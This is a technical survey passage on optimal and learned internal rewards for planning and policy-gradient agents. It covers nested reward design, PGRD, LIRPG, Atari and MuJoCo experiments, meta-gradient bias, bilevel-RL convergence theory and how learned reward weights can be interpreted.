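Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts. The actor-agent plans with an internal reward and acts. The critic-agent chooses that internal reward, and its own reward is the objective reward. At each step, the critic receives the latest observation and objective reward, along with the actor's last action and internal state, and then picks the internal reward the actor plans with next. For the critic, the actor is part of the environment. They call this design nested optimal reward and control because the search for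 a good policy takes place inside the search for a good reward.

The design does not fix how the computing budget is split between the actor and the critic. The critic uses as much time as its method needs, and the designer compensates by giving the actor a shallower search or fewer trajectories. Bratman and colleagues measured processor time per decision over a range of settings, then compared the best plain planner with the best nested agent that fit each budget.

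PGRD can serve as the critic whenever the actor's policy is differentiable with respect to the reward. If the designer has only a short list of candidate rewards, the critic can instead use a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value. Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that one choice does not affect the value of the next, which is false here because each reward changes the state in which the actor starts with the next one. A good reward may also take many steps to improve the actor's results. AtEase, the bandit method Bratman and colleagues relied on most, therefore keeps each reward for a while before judging it.

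They also sketch a theorem about AtEase. If the effect of the starting position fades in finite time, the agent will probably come close to the return of the best reward on the list, after a number of steps that is polynomial in that time. But the theorem only covers agents with the same planner, and a plain agent could have used the critic's computing time to plan further ahead. The case for strong mitigation therefore depends on experiments.

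### Equal time per decision

The first experiment used a larger version of the bird's corridors. Each corridor ended in permanent food worth 0.01, and one of them also held a meal worth 1. The plain agents searched every path to a depth between 3 and 11. The nested agents added three terms to the objective reward, one each for squares not visited recently, rarely tried actions and distance to the meal. Bratman and colleagues measured the return over 20,000 steps, including those the critic spent learning.

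The nested agents did better than the plain planner with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, and worse with more. The plain planner behaved optimally at depth 11. Most of the other grid experiments used UCT, with depths of 5 to 35 and 50 to 1,000 trajectories. The taxi problem, in which the agent carries a passenger to a destination, used a related planner that learns values from simulated trajectories.

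| Experiment | Agent's model | When the nested agent did better |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid | Not specified | Below about 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger grid with pits | Given, correct | Below about 8 ms |
| Larger grid with pits | Learned | At every budget tested |
| Grid with dark rooms | Given, wrong | Below about 2 ms |
| Grid with dark rooms | Learned | At every budget tested |
| Taxi | Given, correct | Below about 4 ms |

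The crossing points fit the theory that a different reward can help only a bounded agent. They also depend on the computer and the size of the problem, so the 8-millisecond figure does not generalize to other setups.

With learned models, the nested agents led partly because their rewards encouraged exploration, which gave them better models sooner. A plain planner can't make up for missing observations by planning longer, so a fairer comparison would have had it spend some of its time on an ordinary exploration method. All the agents that learned a model did act at random one time in ten, but that is a crude way to explore.

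In the small grid, the nested agents could also use distance to the meal, a strong hint that the plain planner had no way to use. Part of the gain may therefore come from what the designer knew about the problem rather than from PGRD.

The taxi critic used Q-learning, not gradients, to learn which of 36 rewards to give in each situation, in effect choosing subgoals for the planner. A critic that had to choose one reward for all situations did poorly. The Q-learning critic also did poorly when the actor was still learning its model, perhaps because the actor's response to each reward kept changing.

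Othello was a harder test, again with PGRD as the critic. Its reward had one weight for each square of the board. Both kinds of agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent that searched to a depth of 20 with 100 trajectories. With the same planner settings, nested agents were much slower than plain agents. At a depth of 25 with 500 trajectories, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move because it spent almost half its time on the reward. Even so, for the same time per move, nested agents with shallower or narrower searches did better than plain agents on both the standard board and a six-by-six one.

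This is better evidence than the grids provide, because no plain planner in the experiment came near perfect play. But it is evidence about only one opponent. PGRD could adapt the reward to that opponent's weaknesses over thousands of games, while the plain agent's search assumed an opponent that always made its best move.

A designer can also spread the computation needed to find a reward over many tasks. In the food-and-shelter maze, Guo and colleagues compared their four agents at equal time per decision, with UCT depths from 1 to 6 and between 200 and 600 trajectories. At every time limit, the best agent was one that predicted its starting reward from earlier tasks. The prediction took very little time compared with the search, so dropping it would have freed almost no time for planning.

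Guo and colleagues also gave each router in a simulated network its own planning agent and internal reward. The reward features could represent any policy, so the researchers tried OLPOMDP with the same features and found it far slower than PGRD with UCT. In this case planning reduced the experience needed, which may matter more than computing time for an agent already at work. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) likewise had each member of a team learn its own reward by gradient ascent while planning for a shared objective.

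### A reward computed from the screen

All these rewards used hand-chosen features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh, Lewis and Honglak Lee, 2016) replaced the features with a neural network and tested it on Atari 2600 games. The planner, UCT, used the game emulator as a perfect model. Before each decision, it simulated 100 trajectories, each 100 frames long, or less than two seconds of play. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, so each trajectory held about 25 actions.

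The network takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey. Two layers of small filters scan the images for patterns, a third layer combines the results, and the output is one number for each possible action. That number is the reward bonus. The internal reward is

$$R(s,a;\theta)=R_O(s,a)+\mathrm{CNN}(s,a;\theta)$$

where CNN stands for the convolutional neural network and θ for its weights, of which the layer sizes imply about 680,000. The bonus cannot remove the objective reward from the sum, although a large enough bonus can outweigh it.

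UCT's score for an action is the average return of the trajectories that began with it, so every imagined reward has a known share in some score. Let b_i be the first action of trajectory i, n(b_i) the number of trajectories that began with that action, and a the action the agent took in the game. With τ = 1, raising the reward at step h of trajectory i by a small amount changes the log-probability of a at the rate

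$$\delta_{i,h}=\left[\mathbf{1}(b_i=a)-\mu(b_i)\right]\frac{\gamma^{h}}{n(b_i)}$$

The first term in the bracket is 1 if the trajectory began with the action the agent took, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 60 trajectories begin by going left and 40 by going right, and the agent goes left, which had a probability of 0.7. With γ = 0.99, δ for the third step (h = 2) is 0.3 × 0.98/60, or about 0.0049, on each trajectory that began left, and −0.3 × 0.98/40, or about −0.0074, on each that began right. These values sum to zero over all 100 trajectories, so a bonus that was the same everywhere would not affect the choice.

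Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a network affects its output, then converts the δ values into a gradient for θ, summing the contributions of all the simulated steps, about 2,500 per decision. If the agent goes left and then scores points, the update raises the network's bonuses for screens like those simulated after going left and lowers them for screens like those simulated after going right. Like the earlier version for UCT, this calculation ignores how the reward affects which trajectories the search explores.

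The original update made the network's weights diverge, so the researchers replaced it with a method that Weaver and Tao had published in 2001. It subtracts a baseline b, the running average of the objective reward, before multiplying by the trace:

$$g_{t+1}=g_t+(r_t-b)\,z_{t+1}$$

The baseline reduces noise and also lets the agent learn from steps on which it scores no points. If the agent usually scores, r_t − b is negative on such a step, so the update changes θ to make the agent's recent choices less likely. The original PGRD with λ = 0 would have left θ unchanged.

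The agent sums g over a whole life in the game and updates θ only when the life ends, so the reward no longer changes while the agent acts. The updates use Adam, a common optimizer that scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam may help with PGRD's sensitivity to the scale of the features, and summing over a life averages out some noise. The researchers report no runs that separate the effects of these changes, so the baseline may not be the only reason learning is stable.

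### Twenty-five games

The researchers left out games such as Pong and Boxing, in which plain UCT already gets the highest possible score. They trained the bonus on each of the remaining 25 for 5,000 games or a million steps, whichever came first, then froze it and averaged the score over 20 more games.

The bonus improved the score significantly in 18 of the 25 games. It multiplied the score by more than ten in four games and by between two and ten in another seven. The median multiplier over all 25 games was 1.66. In the seven games without a significant gain, the multiplier ranged from 0.81 to 1.10.

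Tuning explains less of this than it might in the bird experiments, where Sorg and colleagues chose settings separately for each curve. The Atari researchers tried four learning rates on Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, then used the best one for every game. Results on those two games may slightly overstate the method's benefit, but the researchers didn't use the other 23 to choose the rate.

Running the network raised the time per decision from about 200 milliseconds to about 300. To see whether plain UCT could make better use of the extra time, the researchers gave it either twice the depth or twice the number of trajectories. Both versions took slightly longer than UCT with the bonus. A selection of mean scores shows how much the comparison varied:

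| Game | Plain UCT | Twice the depth | Twice the trajectories | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 22,755 | 826,785 |
| Q*bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 4,456 | 47,599 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 72,968 | 67,166 | 121,472 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 79 | 746 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 77,211 | 60,353 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 109,083 | 144,410 | 103,351 |

The bonus still beat the better of the two larger searches in 15 of the 18 games where it had helped, all except Asterix, Robotank and Space Invaders. It was behind in the other seven games, so overall it led in 15 games and trailed in 10. The median ratio fell to 1.26. In Breakout the advantage shrank from a factor of 15 to 1.45, so a deeper search would have supplied much of the gain. That was not the case in Star Gunner and Q*bert, where the bonus kept its lead by factors of 25 and 7.

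The comparison slightly favours plain UCT by using the better of its two versions in each game, but it favours the bonus much more by leaving out training. At 0.3 seconds each, a million training decisions would take about 83 hours per game, not counting the gradient calculations. Bratman and colleagues, by contrast, included the critic's computation and early mistakes in their comparison. The Atari result shows that a finished bonus is worth the time it takes to run, but whether it is worth training depends on how long the agent will use it.

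Plain UCT cannot use 83 hours of preparation because it starts each search afresh. Another learner could have used that time to learn, for example, a value for the last state of each trajectory from the same screens. Neither the Atari experiments nor the earlier equal-time comparisons included such a planner. These results support using some computation to learn a reward instead of searching more, but they don't show whether a reward is the best thing to learn.

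### Learned guides for search since then

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that trains a planner's reward by following the gradient of the objective return through the tree search. Recent systems do combine learning with tree search, including Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes UCT. Many of them work with language models, and the learned part usually predicts success.

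In *DecoupleSearch* (2025), a language model has two added outputs that estimate values during the search. Training uses both correct and incorrect solution paths from earlier searches and penalises errors in the predicted values. *KARL* (2026) describes a search that extends several candidate continuations of an answer and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of success. A separate small language model, trained on completed answers, predicts this chance.

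Learning to predict is easier than PGRD's task in one respect, because it requires only recorded outcomes and not the derivative of the search. But an accurate prediction is not always what a limited search needs, as the leaf values for UCT in Marble Maze showed.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) addresses planning with a simulator that does not match the world. It changes how the search combines returns and how it rewards exploration, and proves that the value estimate at the current state converges at a rate of n^(−1/2) in the number of simulations, comparable to the standard method. PGRD would instead keep the search unchanged and adjust the reward to compensate for the simulator's errors, but it has no convergence guarantee when the search is UCT.

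An agent can also learn how much computing to do. The Atari agent took 300 milliseconds to choose an action for four frames, which last about 67 milliseconds on a real console, so the game had to pause. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the game keeps running while the agent chooses, and the agent learns a policy for how much tree search to do before acting, whereas Bratman and colleagues fixed the depth and number of trajectories for a whole run.

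*RF-Agent* (2026) reverses the arrangement by using tree search to design the reward. Each node contains a reward function written by a language model and feedback from training a policy on it. The search picks promising nodes, and the language model writes new rewards based on them and on the history of the rest of the tree. RF-Agent can change a reward's whole form in one step, which PGRD cannot, but it has to train a policy for every candidate.

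## Agents that learn a policy instead of planning

When a planning agent's internal reward changes, its behaviour changes at the next step because it plans again with the new reward. An agent that learns a policy responds more slowly. Its behaviour depends on policy weights w, and the reward affects only how the agent changes those weights at the next update. If the agent stopped learning, changing its reward would not affect its behaviour.

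PGRD cannot handle such an agent without modification. It differentiates the probability of each action with respect to θ, and that derivative is zero when w is held fixed. The designer instead needs to know how θ affects the next w. Each θ also no longer has a single objective return, which PGRD's convergence theorem requires, because two agents with the same current reward may behave differently if their past rewards differed.

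### An early attempt over whole lifetimes

Dabney and Barto worked on this problem at the University of Massachusetts in 2010, the year PGRD appeared. Their agent learned with SARSA, revising a table of action values after every step, and chose its actions with a softmax policy. Each reward changed the table and so influenced every later choice. Dabney and Barto recorded a whole lifetime, then worked backwards from the last step, applying the chain rule to each revision of the table. This gave them the gradient of the lifetime's total fitness with respect to the reward, which they used to change the reward once per lifetime.

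In the world where the agent opens boxes to get food, the gradient search took 30 lifetimes to find a reward that slightly beat the best one from exhaustive search, with a total fitness of 13,833 against 13,374 in the same test environments. A simple reward based on fitness scored 11,847. But the gradient search improved results for some arrangements of the boxes and worsened them for others. In the food-and-water world, the search took more than 100 lifetimes. If an agent earned no fitness in its lifetime, there was no gradient to follow, so Dabney and Barto changed the reward at random and tried again.

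The gradients also tended to vanish or explode as they were propagated back through the agent's lifetime. Dabney and Barto suggested propagating them through only the last few steps, which would also allow the reward to change during a lifetime, but they did not test this.

### The gradient through one policy update

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, follow the gradient through a single update. Their algorithm, LIRPG, works with agents that learn by policy gradient and need no model. The internal reward is the objective reward plus a learned bonus b, multiplied by a constant κ:

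$$R(s,a;\theta)=R_O(s,a)+\kappa\,b(s,a;\theta)$$

The agent first acts with its current weights w and records what happens. It then makes an ordinary policy gradient update, using the internal reward:

$$w'=w+\eta\sum_t G_t(\theta)\,\nabla_w\log\mu(a_t\mid s_t;w),\qquad G_t(\theta)=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}R(s_i,a_i;\theta)$$

Here η is the step size for the policy, and G_t is the discounted internal reward from step t onwards. The update makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

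The designer wants the new weights w′ to produce a high objective return U. Since θ affects U only through w′, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta U(w')=\nabla_{w'}U(w')\;\nabla_\theta w'$$

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, calculated with the objective reward alone and at the new weights. The second comes from differentiating the update. The old weights w and the objective reward do not contain θ, so only the bonus remains. Multiplying the two factors gives

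$$\nabla_\theta U(w')=\eta\kappa\sum_t k_t\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\theta b(s_i,a_i;\theta),\qquad k_t=\nabla_{w'}U(w')\cdot\nabla_w\log\mu(a_t\mid s_t;w)$$

The number k_t is positive if making the action at step t more likely would raise the objective return. In that case, the gradient raises the bonus for that action and, with a discount, for the actions that followed it. If k_t is negative, the gradient lowers these bonuses. The agent then moves θ a small distance along the gradient and repeats the process from w′.

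### Using the same experience twice

To estimate the first factor properly, the agent would have to act again with its new weights, which would double the experience it needs. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old experience and correct for the change of policy by importance weighting:

$$\nabla_{w'}U(w')\approx\sum_t G^O_t\,\frac{\nabla_{w'}\,\mu(a_t\mid s_t;w')}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t;w)}$$

G^O_t is the discounted objective reward from step t onwards. Dividing by the old probability gives extra weight to actions that the new policy takes more often. If the update raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, that action counts one and a half times as much. The formula corrects only for the action at step t, not for changes in how often the agent reaches that state or in what it does afterwards, so it is accurate only if the update is small.

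Suppose the bird again chooses between two corridors, with a worm in the upper one, and goes up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The only reward parameter is a bonus θ for going up. Both w and θ start at 0, and η and κ are 1.

The bird goes up and eats the worm. The gradient of the log-probability of going up is 1 − p = 0.5, so w rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. The slope of p at the new weight is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235, and dividing this by the old probability of 0.5 gives 0.47. The bonus affects w′ at a rate of ηκ × 0.5 = 0.5. The gradient for θ is therefore 0.47 × 0.5, or about 0.235. With a step size of 0.1, the bonus becomes 0.0235.

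The bird goes up on its next choice with probability 0.62, whatever the value of θ. The bonus matters only when the bird next succeeds. That success raises w from 0.5 to 0.886, compared with 0.878 without the bonus.

In this example, reusing experience also makes the estimate of the first factor too high. With fresh experience, the factor would average 0.235, half of the estimate. The error arises because the same success is used both to produce the update and to judge it, and importance weighting does not correct for that. The error shrinks when each update combines many episodes.

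### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG with two standard policy gradient methods. A2C (advantage actor-critic) runs 16 copies of the agent in parallel and reduces noise with a second network that predicts the return. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains on each batch of experience several times while limiting how much the policy can change. In both cases, a neural network produced the bonus and an additional network predicted the objective return.

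A2C played Atari games, learning from the screen. PPO controlled five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. To make the robots' task harder, the researchers withheld the objective reward and gave the agent the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. Their main results are for 20 steps. They compared LIRPG with the plain learner and with one that received a small constant bonus for every step it stayed alive.

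| | Atari with A2C | MuJoCo with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15 | 5 |
| Runs per task | 5 | 10 |
| Length of each run | 50 million steps | 1 million steps |
| Settings tried for LIRPG on each task | 24 combinations | None |
| Better than the plain learner | 15 | 4 (worse on Ant) |
| Better than a constant bonus | 13 | 4 (about equal on HalfCheetah) |

LIRPG's win in every Atari game is less impressive than it looks, because its results are the best of 24 combinations of settings for each game, while the plain learner used its default settings throughout. The researchers tuned the constant bonus on only two games. On a scale based on human scores, LIRPG's gain exceeded ten per cent in nine games. In the other six the gain was smaller, and picking the best of 24 could account for much of it. The researchers also chose games in which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave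 room for improvement.

The robot tasks are the better test because the tuning favoured the constant bonus. The researchers picked the best constant bonus for each task but used the same LIRPG settings for every task. LIRPG still did better on most of the five tasks, though that is a small number of tasks.

They also trained the robots' policies on the learned bonus alone, using the objective reward only to train the bonus network. This worked about as well as training the policies on both rewards for three of the five robots, worse for Hopper, and better for HalfCheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have taught the robots to move forward, so the learned bonus must have carried most of the information in the objective reward.

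These agents learned the policy and the bonus in the same run, so their results include the period when the bonus was still poor, unlike the earlier Atari scores for UCT with a frozen bonus.

### Rewards that pay off late

LIRPG evaluates a change in the bonus by the objective return after one policy update, so a bonus that would help the agent only after many updates looks useless or harmful.

The agent in the earlier example can eat a worm worth 0.6 or try for a fish worth 1, which takes five right choices in a row. It rarely succeeds at first, so a bonus for trying to fish would lower the objective return after the next update, and LIRPG would reduce the bonus. Fishing becomes the better option only when the agent gets each of the five choices right more than about 90% of the time. A bonus could keep it practising until then, but the gradient through one update does not include that later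 benefit.

The delayed rewards in the robot experiments probably suited LIRPG better. If the objective reward for a good movement arrives up to 20 steps late, a bonus given immediately can improve the next update.

Most direct evidence of this bias comes from attempts to learn the step size rather than the reward. Reducing the step size immediately lowers the noise in a network's weights but slows its progress for the rest of training. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), methods that optimized the step size over the next 100 or even 1,000 updates did much worse than a fixed, hand-tuned step size, and sometimes nearly halted training.

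Looking only a short way ahead might bias the tuning of rewards less than the tuning of step sizes. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) points out that the step size changes how fast a learner approaches its final solution but not the solution itself. Several earlier studies of quantities that do change the final solution found no significant bias from looking a short way ahead. These findings are somewhat reassuring for a bonus that changes which policy the agent finally prefers, but not for an exploration bonus, which is useful mainly for what the agent learns along the way.

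A badly chosen value estimate can make an agent short-sighted too. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) studied agents that tune their own discount factor. These agents estimated the designer's return with a network trained on the learned discount. This discount was usually lower than the designer's, so the agents favoured quick rewards. On a toy problem this caused learning to fail completely, and training a separate estimate with the designer's discount fixed it. LIRPG already has a separate network for the objective return, so it avoids this error.

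### Following more updates

The obvious remedy is to follow the gradient through more updates. If g(w,θ) is the direction of the policy update, then w_{k+1} = w_k + ηg(w_k,θ), and the effect of θ builds up as

$$\frac{dw_{k+1}}{d\theta}=\left(I+\eta\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}\right)\frac{dw_k}{d\theta}+\eta\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}$$

The last term is the direct effect of θ on the latest update, and LIRPG uses only this term. The other term, in which I is the identity matrix, carries forward the effect of θ on earlier updates.

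This equation also shows why gradients through many updates can become very small or very large. With a single weight and a bracket of 0.9 at every update, the effect of the first update shrinks to about 1.5% of its original size after 40 updates. If the bracket is 1.1, the effect grows 45-fold. The bracket contains second derivatives of the return, which the agent has to estimate from noisy experience. The computer also has to store every intermediate update, and an agent that looks 40 updates ahead must either change its reward less often or repeat much of the calculation for each change.

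*One Step at a Time* (2021) measured the trade-off between bias and noise in reinforcement learning, using a 40-update gradient as the reference. Gradients through more updates were closer to the reference on average but noisier. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) found in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that common ways of estimating the second derivatives always add bias and can also add noise. They consider it infeasible to follow the gradient through the whole of a long training run.

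*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) describes a way to look ahead with less computation. After a few updates, the learner makes some more, and the weights it reaches become a target for the weights it had before the extra updates. The gradient passes only through the first few updates, but the target contains information from the later ones. The learner still has to perform the extra updates, and the quality of the target depends on the quality of the learning that produced it.

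### Differentiating the end point

Instead of following the path, a designer can differentiate its end point. Let J(w,θ) be the internal return and w*(θ) the weights that maximise it. At the maximum the gradient of J with respect to w is zero, and it must stay zero as θ changes. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{dw^{*}}{d\theta}=-\left[\nabla_w^2J\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}J$$

This is the implicit gradient, which takes the same amount of computation however many updates the agent needed to reach w*. For example, J = θw − w²/2 is highest at w* = θ. Its second derivatives are ∂²J/∂w² = −1 and ∂²J/∂θ∂w = 1, so the formula gives dw*/dθ = 1, which matches differentiating w* = θ directly.

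*Learning to Self-Modify Rewards with Bi-Level Gradients* (Boyd, Syambhale and Callaghan, 2023), a preprint without peer review, proposes using implicit gradients to learn rewards. This requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million weights, so in practice the inverse has to be approximated. The formula also assumes that the agent has finished learning, which is not true in the middle of a run.

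Another limitation of the implicit gradient for reward design is that it is zero for any reward that speeds up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns, as potential-based shaping can. A designer following this gradient would never find such a reward, however much time it saved. Implicit gradients can help an agent whose policy cannot represent optimal behaviour, but they offer little to one whose only limit is time, like the agent whose best reward for a short life discouraged fishing.

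### Convergence when the agent learns

Recent theory treats reward and policy learning as a two-level problem. At the lower level, the agent finds the best policy for its reward. At the upper level, the designer chooses the reward whose best policy does well on some other objective. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how much experience one such algorithm needs in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. Their result covers continuous states and actions, while earlier results covered only finite ones.

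Their algorithm avoids second derivatives by training two policies. One has weights w* and maximises the internal return J. The other has weights w_σ and maximises J + σU, where σ is a small positive number, so it leans slightly towards the designer's objective. The gradient for the reward is then approximately

$$\nabla_\theta U\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta J(w_\sigma,\theta)-\nabla_\theta J(w^{*},\theta)}{\sigma}$$

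When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇J is the discounted amount of each feature that a policy collects. The formula therefore raises the weight on features that the policy leaning towards the objective collects more of.

In the simple example, suppose the designer's objective is U = −(w − 1)²/2, which is highest at w = 1. At θ = 0 the true gradient is 1. With σ = 0.1, the two policies are w* = 0 and w_σ = 0.091, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.91. A smaller σ brings the estimate closer to 1, but dividing by a smaller number magnifies any noise in the difference.

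Gaur and colleagues measure success by the average squared gradient of the upper objective. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce this average to ε plus an error due to the value network. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as many samples. As with PGRD's theorem, the reward may still be far from the best one.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

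- Wherever a policy falls short of the best one for its reward, the gradient is large enough to improve it (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition).
- The returns vary smoothly with both w and θ, and so do their second derivatives.
- A neural network can approximate the value of every policy.
- Every action keeps at least some minimum probability.
- The designer has unbiased estimates of the gradient of the upper objective.

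The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is the hardest to accept because it rules out an agent that settles for worms when fishing would earn more, and such an agent might need a different reward. The algorithm also trains both policies almost to convergence before each change of reward. A designer with only one agent would have to let it spend part of its lifetime following the second policy.

The more recent *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses a method closer to how people run these algorithms, with policy, value estimate and reward trained together in a single loop. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, so reducing ε tenfold takes about a hundred times as much experience. It allows continuous states but only a finite number of actions. The value network must build on fixed features that can represent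 the true values, the experience must cover those features well enough, and training must start from suitable weights. The agent also receives a fixed penalty for departing from a reference policy, and the guarantee concerns the best policy under that penalty.

Besides simplifying the proofs, such penalties can determine which of several equally good policies the agent learns. If the internal reward values two corridors equally and only one contains a worm, the agent's best policy could earn the full objective return or none of it. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward shaping as a two-level problem and notes this difficulty. Either the agent's best policy must be unique, all its best policies must give the same objective return, or the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning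 with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the agent extra reward for acting randomly, so that each reward has a single best set of policy weights. In the two-corridor example, the agent would then go each way half the time.

These theorems describe the policy at the end of learning, while LIRPG's experiments measured progress during a limited run. Bahrpeyma grades LIRPG G4, the grade for methods that rely on measured performance without a formal guarantee. He gives a G3 to ROSA, a 2023 method whose convergence proof treats reward design as a game and makes further assumptions about approximation.

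### Language models

Companies and researchers train language models by reinforcement learning too, often with an objective reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 74% of groups when a one-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems.

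One approach trains a second language model, the critic, alongside the first. The first model attempts a question, the critic comments on the attempt, and the first model tries again. The objective reward for the revised answer trains both models, so the critic learns to write comments that lead to correct answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair got 46.6% right. A model trained without feedback got 36.6%, and adding comments from an untrained critic raised this to 39.6%. The seven-point gap between the trained and untrained critics is the better measure of what training the critic adds, since the model could revise its answer in both cases.

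Like LIRPG, this method has two levels within one training run, but its critic produces text rather than a number, and the critic's gradient doesn't pass through the first model's weight update. A good internal reward sometimes leads the agent to value something the designer does not, but this critic cannot do that because both levels have the same objective.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) adapts a different quantity during training, how randomly the model picks each word. It states the exact two-level problem, describes it as not directly tractable and solves a simpler version. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) does learn a numerical bonus for a language model, but trains it beforehand to rank preferred answers above rejected ones and then freezes it, so the bonus cannot respond to what the model learns during the run.

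## What the learned rewards encode

A designer can judge an adapted reward by the return it produces, without looking at θ. But if θ contains a goal, the designer might be able to reuse it in another environment or with another agent, and a person might learn something by reading it. PGRD doesn't guarantee that θ contains a goal, because it adjusts θ only to raise one agent's objective return. The learned θ may encode a goal, a hint about how to reach one, a correction for a fault in the agent's model, or some mixture of these.

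### From naming a goal to dictating each action

In the last chapter of his thesis, Sorg describes a range of possible rewards. At one end is a reward of 1 in a goal state and 0 everywhere else. The agent has to find its own route, and any policy could turn out to be the best one, depending on where each action leads. At the other end is a reward that dictates a policy π:

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

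With this reward, planning further ahead doesn't change which action the agent chooses. The prescribed action gives 0 now, and the agent can keep getting 0 by continuing to take prescribed actions, so that action scores 0 at any planning depth. Any other action gives −1 now and at best 0 afterwards, so it scores −1. The agent's model doesn't affect these scores, because the agent can take the prescribed action in whatever state the model predicts.

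Most rewards fall between these two extremes. For instance, a reward for reaching the left-hand column of the bird's grid gives the bird a subgoal but leaves it to find the way there.

A planner that cannot look far ahead needs more help from its reward. When the bird can see the worm, there are 27 combinations of their positions. With the objective reward, the bird's plans reach the worm from only some of them:

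| Planning depth | Positions from which a plan reaches the worm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 27 |
| 2 | 9 of 27 |
| 4 | 19 of 27 |
| 6 | 27 of 27 |

From the other positions, θ has to make the bird prefer one action. At depth 4, a few subgoals would be enough. At depth 0, θ itself has to pick out the right move in 24 of the 27 positions, so the reward effectively acts as a policy. Since PGRD follows the gradient for its planner, a shallower planner should push θ towards specifying individual moves rather than a few subgoals.

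This follows from how planning works, but Sorg and colleagues did not test it, and they reported no learned weights for any planning depth.

### Exploring, and avoiding what the model gets wrong

The recency features encourage the agent to go where it has not been lately, which is useful only because it might find something there. For the bird that could not see the worm, the best weights were 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on eating. Sorg explains that the recency bonus has to make the bird explore and also outweigh the model's false predictions that a worm is nearby.

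With these weights, the bird gets very little of its internal reward from worms, although worms were all the designer cared about. It ate 0.0745 worms per step, which contributed about 0.011. If it typically waited ten steps before repeating an action in the same state, the recency bonus contributed about 0.89, and worms made up little more than 1% of the internal reward.

The Dark Room agent's reward compensates for a different fault. The agent is a bird whose location sensor failed in one room, and its best reward kept it out of that room. Sorg found the weights on the reward's three terms (eating, poor predictions and rarely tried actions) by trying many combinations in simulation, not by gradient ascent.

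To measure poor predictions, the agent keeps a running error ρ for each kind of outcome its model predicts. After each step it updates

$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+0.1\,(\delta-\rho)$$

where δ is 1 minus the predicted probability if the outcome occurred, and minus the predicted probability if it did not. Suppose a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model predicts exactly that. The error is +0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, so ρ stays around zero. Chance alone therefore brings little penalty. Now suppose the model gives the bird an even chance of leaving the dark room on the far side, but it comes out on the near side ten times in a row. The errors all have the same sign, and ρ for the far side falls to about −0.33. The feature in the reward is the average of ρ² over the three things the model predicts: the bird's location, the worm's location and whether the bird is hungry.

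Sorg then tested the idea in a second world with a fan in the bottom middle square. The fan blows away from the worm, and a bird in that square fails to move as intended 95% of the time. The bird's model cannot represent this, because it assumes that the worm's position has no effect on where the bird goes next. Sorg searched for the best weights in this Windy World too, and then swapped the two rewards:

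| Reward (eating, poor predictions, rarely tried actions) | Worms per step in Dark Room | Worms per step in Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward (1, 0, 0) | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in Dark Room (0.267, −0.963, 0.047) | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in Windy World (0.219, −0.975, 0.048) | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

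The Dark Room reward kept about 95% of the gain in Windy World, and rounding the weights had little effect. The two searches independently found nearly the same weights.

The size of a weight means little without the scale of its feature. The weight that penalizes bad predictions, −0.963, is more than three times the size of the weight for eating, 0.267. But in the example above, the feature for bad predictions has a value of only about 0.035, so the penalty is about 0.034, an eighth of the reward for a worm.

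### A penalty where the model has no wall

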